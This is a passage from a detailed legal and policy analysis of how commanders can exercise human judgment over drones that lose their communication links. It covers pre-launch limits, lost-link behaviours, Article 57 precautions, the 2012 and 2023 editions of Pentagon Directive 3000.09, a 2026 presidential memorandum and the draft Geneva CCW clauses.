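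## Exercising human judgment before launch

An officer who expects to lose the link to a drone can still decide before launch what it may attack, where, for how long, and what it will do when the link fails. This counts against the fourth premise of the argument from jamming, which holds that people can exercise judgment over an attack only through live approval. Paint and decoys can fool the drone's recognition software, but they can't change the map and time limit that its crew has already loaded.

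### Limits that work without a link

A time limit is the hardest limit to defeat. A cheap quartz clock drifts by less than a tenth of a second an hour, and no transmission can change the clock unless the drone resets it from a satellite signal. The battery also limits flight time, regardless of the software.

An area limit is only as reliable as the drone's estimate of its own position. The crew can allow for error by drawing the boundary well inside the ground they have checked. A short range also helps, since a drone with only enough battery to fly 15 km can't reach a town 40 km away, whatever its software does.

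A target limit is the easiest to defeat because it relies on recognition software. Designers can make it stricter by having the software look for something civilians rarely own. The Harpy, for example, dives only on radar emissions that match its library. But in an AFP interview published in Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, Laurent Gisel, who heads the weapons unit at the International Committee of the Red Cross, warned that such a weapon might hit a radar on infrastructure that civilians also use. The danger would come from the radar's location even if the software recognized the radar correctly, so the crew would have to exclude that place from the search area.

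Crews can also limit the number of strikes. A single-use drone attacks once, so a crew that launches two can cause at most two wrong strikes. A reusable bomber or an armed ground robot needs software that counts its strikes and stops it at the limit.

### What the drone does when the link fails

| Lost-link behavior | What it requires | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Navigation, enough battery for the trip back | Leads the enemy to the crew; brings a live charge over friendly troops |
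| Loiter | Battery, and a place where the link may come back | The enemy shoots it down, or the battery runs out |
| Land | Empty ground | Leaves a bomb for civilians to find and software for the enemy to study |
| Self-destruct | Knowledge of what is underneath | Explodes over a house or a friendly position |
| Carry on | A target or destination, or software that can choose a target | Nobody can stop the attack if the scene changes |

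FPV drones often can't return, because a drone that has used more than half its battery can't get back. Loitering near the jammer is pointless, but backing away can restore the link, since the jamming is at least 16 times weaker 2 km from the jammer than at 500 meters.

A drone set to "carry on" after losing its link may fly to fixed coordinates, finish an attack on a target the operator marked, or start searching for a target. If it starts searching, link loss turns a remotely controlled drone into an autonomous weapon, and the enemy's jammer crew determines when and where that happens. An officer who approves "carry on" without knowing which of these it means exercises little judgment.

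Crews can also combine behaviors. A drone could wait ten seconds, fly back 1 km along its route, try the link again, and then fly to a field that the crew has checked and explode there. Such a sequence takes little more work to program than a single behavior, and the crew can adjust it for each flight.

### What Article 57 requires before launch

Three rules of the law of armed conflict matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids them to attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precaution requires them to take practical steps to spare civilians.

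Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the precautions required in an attack. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the treaty. The United States is not, but *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen 2020) treats these precautions as customary law that binds every state. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organization that also works on the law of war, likewise traces the main duties to the Red Cross's study of customary law.

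Article 57 of Additional Protocol I assigns its duties before an attack to "those who plan or decide upon" it, including people far from the weapon. Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, borrows an example from the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, in which a fighter pilot in bad weather releases a bomb on a target he can't see. A targeting cell that includes a lawyer has already reviewed the target, and the pilot relies on that review, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance. Few people would say this attack lacks human judgment. But the cell reviewed one particular target. When a weapon selects targets itself, people can review only a type of target and an area, so the example supports strikes on known targets better than it supports weapons that search for targets.

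Proportionality is harder to judge in advance. Spoljaric (2024), in *Statement by ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric*, asked how users can determine that an attack will not cause excessive civilian harm if they don't know exactly what, where or when the weapon will strike. One answer is to judge the worst strike that the limits allow. Suppose a drone may attack any military truck on a 2 km road with one farmhouse beside it. The worst strike is on a truck parked against the farmhouse while a family is inside. The planner has to weigh that harm against the value of an ordinary supply truck, even if the army hopes to find a rocket launcher. If the harm would be excessive, the planner must exclude the farmhouse from the area. This method works on empty roads, but in a town the worst strike will nearly always cause excessive harm.

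Article 57 also requires all feasible precautions in the choice of weapons and tactics. States generally read "feasible" as practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. A crew with a fiber-optic drone in stock and a target 12 km away would find it hard to explain why it sent a drone that nobody could stop. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, attackers must choose the one that endangers civilians least. A drone that attacks the first match doesn't compare targets, so the planner has to make that choice when picking the area.

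The article's first paragraph requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, which includes what a weapon does after losing its link to its operator. Jensen quotes the lawyers Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja, who argue that an autonomous aircraft should be able to avoid crashing into civilian objects when that link fails. The rules don't require planners to foresee everything. Queguiner, writing for the Red Cross, calls the precaution rules clear standards of conduct and says their wording is flexible because mistakes are inevitable.

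Jensen argues that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but doesn't require a human to perform it, so a machine could one day do it just as well. The Red Cross replies that the law requires people to make these judgments in context. The case for judgment before launch doesn't need Jensen's argument, because an officer who sets tight limits can accept the Red Cross's view on this point and still do without live approval.

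### Cancelling an attack that nobody can reach

Under Article 57, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Lawyers disagree about how this applies to a weapon that nobody can contact.

On the permissive view, the duty lasts until launch, because the crew has nothing to act on if nothing can become apparent to it afterward. Jensen notes that nobody can call back a missile or a shell after firing it, and he quotes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who trace the problem to the first person who threw a rock in anger.

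On the strict view, the attack continues as long as the weapon flies. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, a reference page from a NATO-accredited cyber defense center, lists people "carrying out" attacks among those who bear the duties of precaution. Gisel points out that a combatant may surrender or be wounded between the weapon's activation and its strike, and so gain legal protection that the weapon may be unable to take into account. A commander who launches a drone with no receiver prevents anyone from acting on such a change.

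Jensen writes that autonomous weapons, unlike a thrown rock, must all be able to cancel or suspend an attack, based on "either evidence provided externally or on evidence developed internally". If he means that a weapon must be able to use both, the later V2U does not meet his requirement because it has no receiver. If one is enough, the V2U's own sensors must be good enough to detect a reason to stop. Small drone cameras would often pick out a bystander too late.

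Long flight times weaken the comparison with artillery. A shell flies for about a minute, while the V2U can fly for up to two hours, long enough for a village to fill with returning residents. The law sets no cutoff between a minute and two hours. The permissive view is convincing for short flights but becomes much less convincing as flights get longer.

An army can also keep the ability to cancel an attack after it loses all other communication with the weapon. Live video needs up to several million bits a second, but a 100-bit recall code sent over ten seconds needs only ten bits a second. If the operator spreads such a slow message over a band 1 MHz wide, the receiver can average out most of the jamming and withstand noise roughly 10,000 times stronger than the signal. In the earlier example of a jammer beside the target, the recall would still get through until the drone was about 300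 meters from the target, or 15 seconds away at 20 m/s.

A drone could listen for a recall code without transmitting anything that radio detectors could pick up. The code would have to be secret and different for each flight, or the enemy could recall the drone. Hills could still block the signal, and someone would need a reason to send it, perhaps something seen by a reconnaissance drone watching the same area. Even so, jamming that prevents live approval doesn't necessarily prevent a veto, and an army that removes the receiver gives up more human control than jamming forces it to.

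### Tying autonomy to the map

Michael Carey, who calls live approval of every strike effectively dead, proposes that commanders exercise judgment through two choices. One is the weapon's program, meaning the types of target it may attack, its rules of engagement and its level of autonomy. He cites as precedent the Aegis air-defense system on warships, whose commanders select a set of rules for a type of threat instead of approving each interception. Gisel accepts that such defenses pose relatively limited risks because they operate on the high seas against missiles with identifiable signatures.

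A warship's commander has time to change a weapon's program as threats change. Carey's Lieber Institute article explains why this doesn't work for an attack drone that crosses an inhabited village, a friendly platoon and empty enemy territory in one flight. No single program suits all three, and the commander can't change the program in flight without a communications link. Using the strictest program throughout would leave most of the drone's abilities unused.

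Carey therefore adds a second choice, a map on which commanders would divide the battlefield into cells and give each a risk classification, a maximum level of autonomy and a time window. Every weapon would also carry a certified rating. In a cell with no civilians or friendly forces, a weapon rated for a given type of target could choose and attack targets by itself until the window closed. In a cell with a hospital, only higher-rated weapons could do so. The rest would need direct human control, so they could not attack while jammed. Armies already restrict fire by place and time, for example with no-fire areas and kill boxes, which are zones that commanders open and close to attack.

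The drone would use motion sensors and its clock to enforce the map. Carey acknowledges that navigation drifts under jamming. He says no weapon should operate autonomously in a cell if its position error exceeds what the cell can tolerate, but he gives no figures.

Suppose a drone flies at 20 m/s. Jamming cut its link and satellite navigation at launch, and fresh snow has made its stored pictures of the ground useless. Its position error starts at 20 meters and grows by 2 meters every second, as in the earlier wind example. The open ground is 4 km long and 3 km wide, and the drone flies down the middle. It may attack only if every position it could be in is inside the open ground.

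| Distance flown, by the drone's own estimate | Possible error | Ground below, if the estimate is right | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 km | 220–320 m | Village | Fly on |
| 5 km | 520 m | Friendly platoon | Fly on |
| 8–8.9 km | 820–910 m | Open ground, near end | Fly on |
| 8.9–10.9 km | 910–1,110 m | Open ground, middle | Attack vehicles |
| 10.9–12 km | 1,110–1,220 m | Open ground, far end | Stop attacking |

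The drone can attack along only 2 km of the 4 km. If the error grew at 4 m/s, the drone could not attack anywhere. If the camera recognized a single landmark at 7 km and reset the error to 20 meters, the usable stretch would grow to about 3.4 km. The drone also can't wait long for a target, because if it hovered over the middle of the open ground, its possible error would reach the sides after about four minutes.

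The crew also has to plan the end of the flight. After 10.9 km the drone may no longer be over the open ground, so if it has found nothing by then, it should destroy itself rather than fly on until its battery runs out. It must also not self-destruct near the village. The village is only 1 km long, but because of the error, the crew has to rule out the stretch from 1.8 to 3.4 km.

In practice, a drone's position error has no fixed maximum, so engineers would choose a circle that contains its true position in, say, 99 flights out of 100. Somebody has to decide whether it is acceptable for the drone to be outside the circle on the remaining flight. Carey leaves that decision to certification, which he admits will never be perfect.

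### Losing permissions fast and regaining them slowly

Conditions can also improve during a flight, a problem Burak Oktenli addresses in a Modern War Institute article. He uses "permission state" to mean the set of actions a weapon's software allows without new human input. The software should withdraw permissions as soon as the link drops or the position error grows too large. If it restores them as soon as a single reading looks good, the enemy can manipulate that reading to make the software restore them.

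On the flight above, suppose the drone receives a satellite position at 9.5 km that appears accurate to 5 meters. The drone's own estimate could be off by 970 meters. If the software accepts any satellite position within 970 meters of that estimate, an enemy who spoofs the signal could leave the drone almost 2 km from where it appears to be, while its reported error is 5 meters. The drone would then attack in the wrong place with full permission.

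Oktenli's rule is that a weapon's permissions should "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". Thermostats use a similar principle. A heater that switches on at 19 degrees and off at 21 doesn't flicker when the room stays near 20. He wants designers to specify what evidence each action needs, and to let a weapon regain a lost permission only after good evidence has persisted or an independent source has confirmed it. A restored permission would apply only to the evidence that justified it, so a new target track or a software change would cancel it. Testers would then try to break the rule with pulsed interference.

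He sets no universal waiting time because a defensive weapon under mass attack needs a different wait than a loitering munition near civilians. Any wait has a drawback. If the satellite position had to agree with recognizable landmarks for 30 seconds, the drone would meanwhile fly 600 meters, almost a third of its usable stretch.

Slow recovery also makes jamming easier. If one second of interference withdraws a permission for 30 seconds, an enemy can deny it continuously by transmitting for one second in every 30. Oktenli recognizes that intermittent interference can take less effort and be harder to locate than constant jamming, but he uses this as a reason against restoring permissions quickly. His answer to constant jamming, letting a cut-off weapon keep some permissions when several onboard sensors agree, also works against intermittent jamming. The drone would lose permission for attacks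 that depend on its position but keep it for others, such as finishing an attack on a vehicle that the operator marked earlier.

### Writing the decisions down

Carey wants every boundary to have an author, a time stamp and an expiry date, so that an investigator could ask whether somebody classified the cell correctly. In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Devitt (2023) proposes recording much more. A commander would sign an "advance control directive" before a weapon went out of contact, modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide.

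A team of commanders, lawyers, engineers and simulation experts would prepare the directive. They would slow down simulations of fast weapons and speed up those of slow ones, such as underwater drones on long patrols, so that people could follow each decision. The directive would describe the weapon, the terrain and weather it suits, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. It would also cover what the weapon does not do. For example, Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel should reveal its position to help people on a stranded ship.

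She thinks a signature counts only if the commander has the relevant facts. A commander whose staff gave them partial information to suit the staff's own agenda could not be morally responsible for the result. Her condition is more demanding than Carey's record of who drew which boundary, which would show that a commander signed but not what the commander understood.

Devitt acknowledges that the medical comparison gives reasons for doubt. Much evidence shows that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because conditions near the end of life change quickly and nobody can discuss every possibility in advance. She adds that a detailed, phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster at Goose Green in the Falklands War. She replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can't change its mind, and that commanders can restrict it to functions they can plan for.

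The preparation Devitt describes suits the crew of an expensive underwater drone better than an FPV crew that launches several drones a day. An army could write one directive for each type of drone and add a one-page sheet for each mission. The weapon's records are a bigger problem. Devitt expects the weapon to provide them when communication resumes, but a single-use drone destroys them when it explodes, so the document written before launch may be the only remaining evidence of what anyone intended.

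### Moving civilians, old maps and bulk approval

Civilians don't stay in the locations marked on a map. In 20 minutes, a pedestrian can walk 1.7 km and a car at 50 km/h can cover almost 17 km. A strip of empty ground around the area can keep pedestrians out, but it would have to be impractically wide to keep out cars, so commanders would need roads that are physically closed, for example by a destroyed bridge.

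Small risks also add up over many flights. If one civilian vehicle on average strays into the area on each flight, and the software mistakes 5 percent of them for military vehicles, 1,000 flights would produce about 50 mistaken identifications.

Designations can become outdated as troops move. In the flight example above, the friendly platoon is 3 km from the open ground and could walk there in 50 minutes, so a designation made an hour earlier can't guarantee that the ground is clear of friendly troops. Carey's expiring windows help if they are shorter than the time the nearest people need to arrive. He calls keeping the designations right as the battle moves "the real work", but says military staffs already collect the intelligence it requires.

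The argument that people can exercise judgment before launch is least convincing where communication links are weakest. A staff usually needs recent video to know that an area is empty, and if a reconnaissance drone can send video from there, a relay might keep the attack drone connected too. A reconnaissance drone can watch from high up and far from the jammer, though, while an attack drone has to fly right to it. Even so, far behind enemy lines, where the case for onboard target selection is strongest, commanders will often be setting boundaries around ground they know little about.

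Commanders may also approve cells without examining them. Suppose staffs divide a belt 1,000 km long and 25 km deep into cells of 1 square km and review each cell every six hours. That makes 100,000 decisions a day. If 100 brigades share the work, each would have to make 1,000 decisions a day, which would take 33 hours at two minutes per decision. By comparison, the 107,000 hits that Ukraine claimed for December 2025 average about 35 a day for each of 100 brigades. This casts doubt on Carey's claim that map decisions can be scaled to what people can deliberately review, while approvals of single strikes can't.

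Closing every cell by default would reduce the work. A brigade that opened 40 squares a day would need 80 minutes to review them. The map would then save the commander's attention only if several drones used each open square, and each of those strikes would get less of the commander's thought. Carey expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells, and he would welcome machine-drafted maps as long as people decide. Yet he criticizes rapid approval of individual strikes as "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". An officer who accepts a machine's map of 1,000 squares in a few minutes is doing the same thing. Staffs could guard against this by planting errors in the drafts and counting how many the officers catch.

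Surrender is harder to deal with because an officer can't predict it when limiting where and when a weapon operates. He can check that a field contains only enemy soldiers, but can't know whether one of them will raise his hands ten minutes later. Ramos's objection that nobody can write criteria in advance for reading a person's intent applies fully here. A truck or a radar can't surrender, although its crew can. The fourth premise is therefore close to true for a weapon that targets people, but false for one that spends a few minutes looking for vehicles on a road that somebody has just checked.

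## United States rules on lost communications

American policy already allows people to exercise judgment before launch, because the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate" judgment rather than live approval. Only the first of the directive's two editions had a rule specifically for a lost communications link.

### The sentence that disappeared

Paragraph 4.c.(1) of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) restricted semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles. They had to be designed so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications," they would not select and attack a target that an authorized operator had not already selected. A drone that lost communications could finish attacking a tank its operator had selected, but it could not choose another target. The rule lasted until January 2023, since a 2017 revision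 changed only office titles and references.

The rule on lost communications was a default that only three senior officials could set aside. Paragraph 4.c listed the weapons that could go through ordinary approval, and all others needed the officials' approval under 4.d. A drone that searched for new targets after losing its link fell outside 4.c.(1), but the officials could still approve it.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) dropped the sentence that barred semi-autonomous weapons from choosing new targets when the link fails, but the ban still follows from its definitions. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to attack only targets an operator has selected, whether or not the link works. Paragraph 1.2.d.(1) exempts these weapons from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously. A drone that starts searching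 by itself after losing its link has such a mode, so it needs the review. Paragraph 2.12.c also forbids combatant commanders, the officers who run American operations in a region or field, from using a weapon this way, or modifying it to work this way, without approval.

Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision was "not a major policy change". Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 edition, analyzed the new one in detail in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023). He noted that the rewritten paragraph makes clear that any weapon with an autonomous mode needs review, but he did not mention the deleted sentence.

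The deletion matters most for drones whose software can do more than their crews allow. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, gives the example of the Altius 600 and 700, made by the American company Anduril. They can recognize and track targets by themselves, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. If only a procedure keeps that operator in the loop, jamming cuts off the operator and leaves the software on board. The 2012 edition required the design itself to prevent an attack in that situation, while the 2023 edition's rules depend on how people intend the weapon to work. A careful designer would still build in the safeguard, but the Pentagon no longer states this explicitly.

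### What the 2023 edition requires when the link fails

The closest thing to a replacement is paragraph 1.2.a.(1)(b), which requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and an area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it can't, it must terminate the engagement or get more operator input before continuing. The 2012 edition limited only the time. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

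Losing the link does not by itself trigger this rule. Suppose officials have approved a drone that chooses its own targets, and its commander lets it attack military trucks on a 4 km stretch of road for 20 minutes. Jamming cuts the link after 5 minutes, and the drone finds a truck after 12. It may attack because it is still within its limits. If it has found nothing after 20 minutes, it must stop, because the operator can't extend the time while the link is jammed. On a sensible reading, it must also stop earlier if it can no longer tell whether a truck is on the permitted stretch.

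The directive's glossary lists jamming, spoofing, decoys and degraded communications as causes of "failure", and designers must minimize the probability and consequences of failures. The Federation of American Scientists quoted the same list from the 2012 edition. The 2023 glossary defines minimizing as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, and expressly says this does not mean removing all risk by never attacking. The directive therefore doesn't require a weapon to abort its attack whenever it is jammed, though a weapon that did so would satisfy the directive's concern for safety.

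The rules cover deception in more detail than link loss. Testers must assume an enemy who takes "realistic and practicable countermeasures", AI software must withstand spoofing, and the armed forces must be able to reprogram it rapidly. However, an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, or the countermeasures its designers expect, change substantially. The Pentagon would have to decide whether software retrained to recognize striped trucks has changed that much. If every new paint pattern required approval before development and again before fielding, an enemy could probably repaint its trucks faster than American officials could approve the updates. The 2023 edition created a working group that can advise on whether a weapon needs the review.

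### The directive applied to four weapons

| Weapon | Place in the 2023 edition | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Drone under radio control | Semi-autonomous, or outside the directive if it is a munition that a person steers by hand | No |
| Fiber-optic drone | Outside the directive if it is a munition that a person steers by hand | No |
| Drone with terminal lock-on | Semi-autonomous | No, unless it also has an autonomous mode |
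| Drone with onboard target selection | Autonomous | Yes, before development and before fielding, unless exempt |

Human Rights Watch (2023) treats remotely operated armed drones as semi-autonomous weapons under the directive. That is clearly right for a bomber drone that drops its charge and returns. A single-use FPV drone is harder to classify because paragraph 1.1.b.(4) excludes munitions "manually guided by the operator". The paragraph mentions laser and wire guidance only as examples, so the exclusion may also cover radio control. If the directive does cover a radio-controlled drone, its designers must reduce the chance that it loses its link and explodes on a house nobody meant to attack, even though the drone doesn't select targets.

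The exclusion for weapons steered by hand is easier to apply to fiber-optic drones, since a person steers them over a physical line until impact. Both editions contain the exclusion, in paragraph 2.b of the older one. But a cable alone doesn't guarantee that a person is steering. A fiber drone with lock-on software is semi-autonomous, and one that starts searching for targets when the cable snaps is autonomous.

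The directive allows terminal lock-on. Its glossary lists homing in on selected targets as a function of semi-autonomous weapons, provided that an operator keeps control over the selection. It also allows munitions that lock on by themselves after launch, if their crews use tactics that make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are in the "acquisition basket", the area the weapon's seeker can see when it switches on. American policy therefore allows a drone to fly through jamming toward a tank formation that a person has chosen and lock on when it gets there. Just Security reports that earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing a selected target after losing their data link.

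The directive does not limit how old the operator's choice of target may be. In Just Security's example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. At 30 km/h, each tank could be 10 km away by then, which leaves an area of more than 300 square kilometers to search. The glossary includes a "particular formation of enemy tanks" as a specific target group, but not a particular model of tank. A swarm that searches 300 square kilometers for tanks is in effect attacking a model of tank. Just Security considers the directive unclear on this point, and no sentence in the directive settles it.

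A drone that chooses its own targets needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and three before fielding. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design lets people exercise judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon", that it accounts for risks to things that are not targets, and that a legal review has taken place. None of the review criteria requires a working communications link. The reference to planning supports Horowitz's view that an informed decision before launch can be enough.

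The main exemptions from the review cover operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, or that defend uncrewed vehicles. These weapons may attack only equipment, so a lethal weapon that selects people as targets always needs the review. A drone sent to hunt supply trucks 100 km behind the front also needs it, because its mission is not defensive.

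Two glossary entries together set a stricter rule on lost links than anything in the main text. One requires that operators of an operator-supervised weapon be able to intervene and stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable, "including in the event of a weapon system failure". The other counts jamming as a cause of failure, so an interceptor whose supervisor loses control whenever the enemy jams it does not seem to qualify for the exemption. The rule became more important in 2023. The older edition exempted weapons located at the crewed bases and vehicles they defended, where, as Scharre explains, people could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The new edition allows the weapon to be elsewhere on a network, so the supervisor may be able to stop it only over a link.

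The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 edition excluded the legal review from such waivers. The 2023 waiver paragraph lacks that exclusion, although another paragraph still requires legal reviews of these weapons.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must notify Congress of any waiver and submit an annual report through 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, so outsiders can't tell whether officials have ever approved or refused a drone that picks its own targets after losing its communications link.

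### The update that the White House ordered

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. Section 3(a) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defense secretary, 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews. By December 4, no published report showed that the Pentagon had issued the update, so the 2023 edition is apparently still in force. The defense committees in Congress may learn of a new edition before the public does, because the Pentagon has to notify them within 30 days of any change.

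The memorandum doesn't mention jamming or lost communications, and its instructions could lead an update to either loosen or tighten the rules. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which might mean a shorter senior review. It also requires AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed."

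If that definition applies to each weapon in flight, a drone that has lost its link isn't controllable, since nobody can monitor or correct it. The definition might instead apply to a whole fleet, in which case officers would study the results of earlier strikes and correct the software before the next launch. That reading fits better with the memorandum's push for rapid adoption, but somebody would have to observe strikes by drones that can't transmit. If the Pentagon copies the word into the directive without choosing between these readings, its rule on lost links will be less clear than it was in 2012.

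### Widen the definition, or tidy it?

In *Defining Autonomy*, published by CSIS a month after the memorandum, Bondar and Mande say the update will matter only if it changes the definition of an autonomous weapon. They would apply the existing test to any agent, whether it is built into a munition or is software that commands one. They argue that people still think of the drone as the weapon, although software at a headquarters may soon choose the target and send the drone.

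Jamming makes this gap easier to see. Suppose headquarters software picks out a truck in reconnaissance video, an officer approves it and 50 other targets within a few seconds, and a drone flies through jamming and homes in on the truck. The drone counts as semi-autonomous because it did not select the target. The directive does not cover systems "that are not weapon systems", which may include the headquarters software. Officially, the officer selected the target, although the software did nearly all the work of choosing it.

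Bondar and Mande would close this gap, but their wording is very broad. It would cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill", which might include software that schedules reconnaissance flights. A handful of senior officials couldn't review all of that carefully. Limiting the wording to software that nominates or assigns targets would deal with the case Bondar and Mande describe.

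They also make the argument from jamming, calling the "tether" to an operator the critical weakness of today's drones. Lock-on and fiber-optic control already weaken that claim. A wider definition would change who has to review the software and answer for it, but it would not keep a drone connected. The two authors want this closer scrutiny alongside faster adoption, and they urge the military to experiment with autonomy in its own exercises now.

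Just Security recommends smaller changes. It asks the Pentagon to explain how tightly bounded a specific target group must be, and where AI systems that plan operations fit among its categories. A clearer limit on target groups would help most with jammed weapons. In the scattered-tank example, an operator with live video could tell the drones which tanks belonged to the formation, while a swarm that has lost contact has only the old sighting. A time limit based on how far the target could have moved would resolve most such cases. The Pentagon could also restore the 2012 sentence it deleted, which would not affect weapons that already comply.

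The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft defense bill for fiscal 2027, which it finished on June 10. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the draft would write the existing review into law. It would also require autonomous weapons to allow supervision by human operators and to include methods of intervention or termination, along with fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. Read literally, these conditions could not be met by a weapon that has lost its link, because a self-destruct timer might count as a method of termination but would not let an operator supervise the weapon.

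The senators probably did not intend to ban weapons that fly out of contact, since the same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of such technology. If the provision survives, someone will have to decide whether it requires supervision to continue through jamming or only to be possible when the link works. It may not survive; the House version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon. The Senate draft would also have the Pentagon's weapons-testing office ensure that autonomous weapons function as expected against adaptive enemies, but Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office by two-thirds.

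### A command for autonomous warfare

While the directive's update is overdue, the Pentagon is reorganizing to buy and field far more uncrewed weapons. CSIS reports a budget request of roughly $54 billion for fiscal 2027 for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which the Pentagon set up in late 2025 with $225 million. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer.

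The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. The president can create it under existing law, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and the buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. In a November 30 memo, the leaders of Project Agincourt, the team planning the command, set deadlines for the Pentagon to send Trump its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and for the command to reach initial capability by October 1 (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

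Officials have justified the command by citing cost and scale. In The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report on the announcement, Hegseth credits cheap computing and commercial manufacturing with spreading "low-cost, high-precision strike" and says that the military needs both quality and quantity. The mission statement in the November memo refers to "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange." No official cites jamming in either source. Analysts such as Bondar and Mande have been more willing to make that argument.

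The public has seen only a speech and a one-page memo, so jamming may still matter to the planners. But cost and scale are reasons to buy many uncrewed weapons of any kind, including drones that people steer. Despite the command's name, its mission statement refers to "unmanned" capabilities and does not call for weapons that select their own targets.

Directive 3000.09 would apply to the new command as it does to existing ones. If the command gains the power to develop weapons, which the services already have, it would have to submit any that choose their own targets for senior review. The day after Hegseth's speech, the Army's acting secretary ordered the service to speed up fielding of autonomous fires, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems by fiscal 2028, which begins on October 1, 2027. If any of the armed systems will choose targets after losing their link, the Army will first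 need both sets of approvals or a waiver.

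## Lost links in the Geneva talks and national positions

The Geneva expert group's December 2025 draft has no sentence on lost communications like the one the Pentagon deleted in 2023. Under the draft, a weapon that its operator can't reach has to meet the same general clauses as any other autonomous weapon. The group revised those clauses several times before adopting its final report on the night of September 4, 2026, so the draft is a better guide to how the rules work than to their final wording.

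### Which jammed weapons the text covers

The clauses apply to any weapon that can choose its own targets, however its crew normally uses it. They therefore cover a drone that can start searching for targets when its radio link fails or its fiber-optic cable snaps.

The text appears not to cover a drone with terminal lock-on if people picked the particular object or formation and the software only steers toward it. That leaves out one of the worst cases of link loss, in which a soldier raises his hands after a drone has locked onto him and lost its link, and nobody can call it off. The Geneva clauses on human control would not apply because a person chose him as the target, though the ordinary law of war still would.

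### What the clauses ask of a weapon nobody can reach

The CCW GGE on LAWS draft asks states to limit the types of target a weapon may attack, how long and where it operates, and how many engagements it may carry out on its own. A crew can load all four limits before launch, and none of them needs a link. The draft says the limits should let the people responsible adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects. A boundary doesn't serve that purpose if the drone can't keep to it. In the earlier example of a drone crossing a village and a friendly platoon, a position error growing by 4 meters a second left it nowhere to attack safely. Its crew could still enter a boundary, but the drone couldn't reliably stay inside it.

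A stronger clause addresses the same problem by prohibiting the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires "in the circumstances of their use". A drone could then be lawful on a quiet stretch of front but prohibited on a jammed one. Commanders in Ukraine could rarely claim that jamming had surprised them, since Ukrainian forces judged as early as 2023 that every Russian line platoon had counter-drone equipment.

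The draft also calls for a human to assess the legal obligations, in particular the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets. An officer can do this before launch, because the clause does not call for an assessment of each target.

The clause on mission parameters is harder to apply. Under it, states should ensure that the weapon can't significantly modify those parameters without human intervention. Suppose an operator flies a drone to a road and has to approve every strike, but the link fails and the software switches to attacking any truck on that road. On a strict reading, the weapon has changed its own mission with no human involved, though on a looser one a human was involved when someone set the drone to behave this way.

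In its closing statement, Türkiye took the loose reading of this clause and gave self-protection and navigation as examples of functions that a human could authorize beforehand. According to the United Nations transcript, no other delegation asked to speak on the point. The record of that meeting therefore contains no objection to the loose reading, though this doesn't prove that the other delegations agreed with it.

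Even on the loose reading, the clause is useful under jamming, because a drone that has lost its link can't expand its area, extend its mission or add a new kind of target unless somebody approved the change in advance.

The clause on deactivation is the only one that seems to need a link. Under it, states would ensure that a weapon can be "deactivated in a timely manner" and/or that it has a built-in way to destroy, deactivate or neutralize itself. An operator can't deactivate a drone whose receiver is jammed, except perhaps with a slow recall code. But because of the "and/or", a state could choose a self-destruct timer instead, which works under any jamming. "In a timely manner" describes only deactivation, so the draft does not specify when the timer must act. Russia's V2U drone can fly for up to two hours. A V2U that destroyed itself when its battery ran out would satisfy the clause,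 and only the separate limit on duration could shorten its search.

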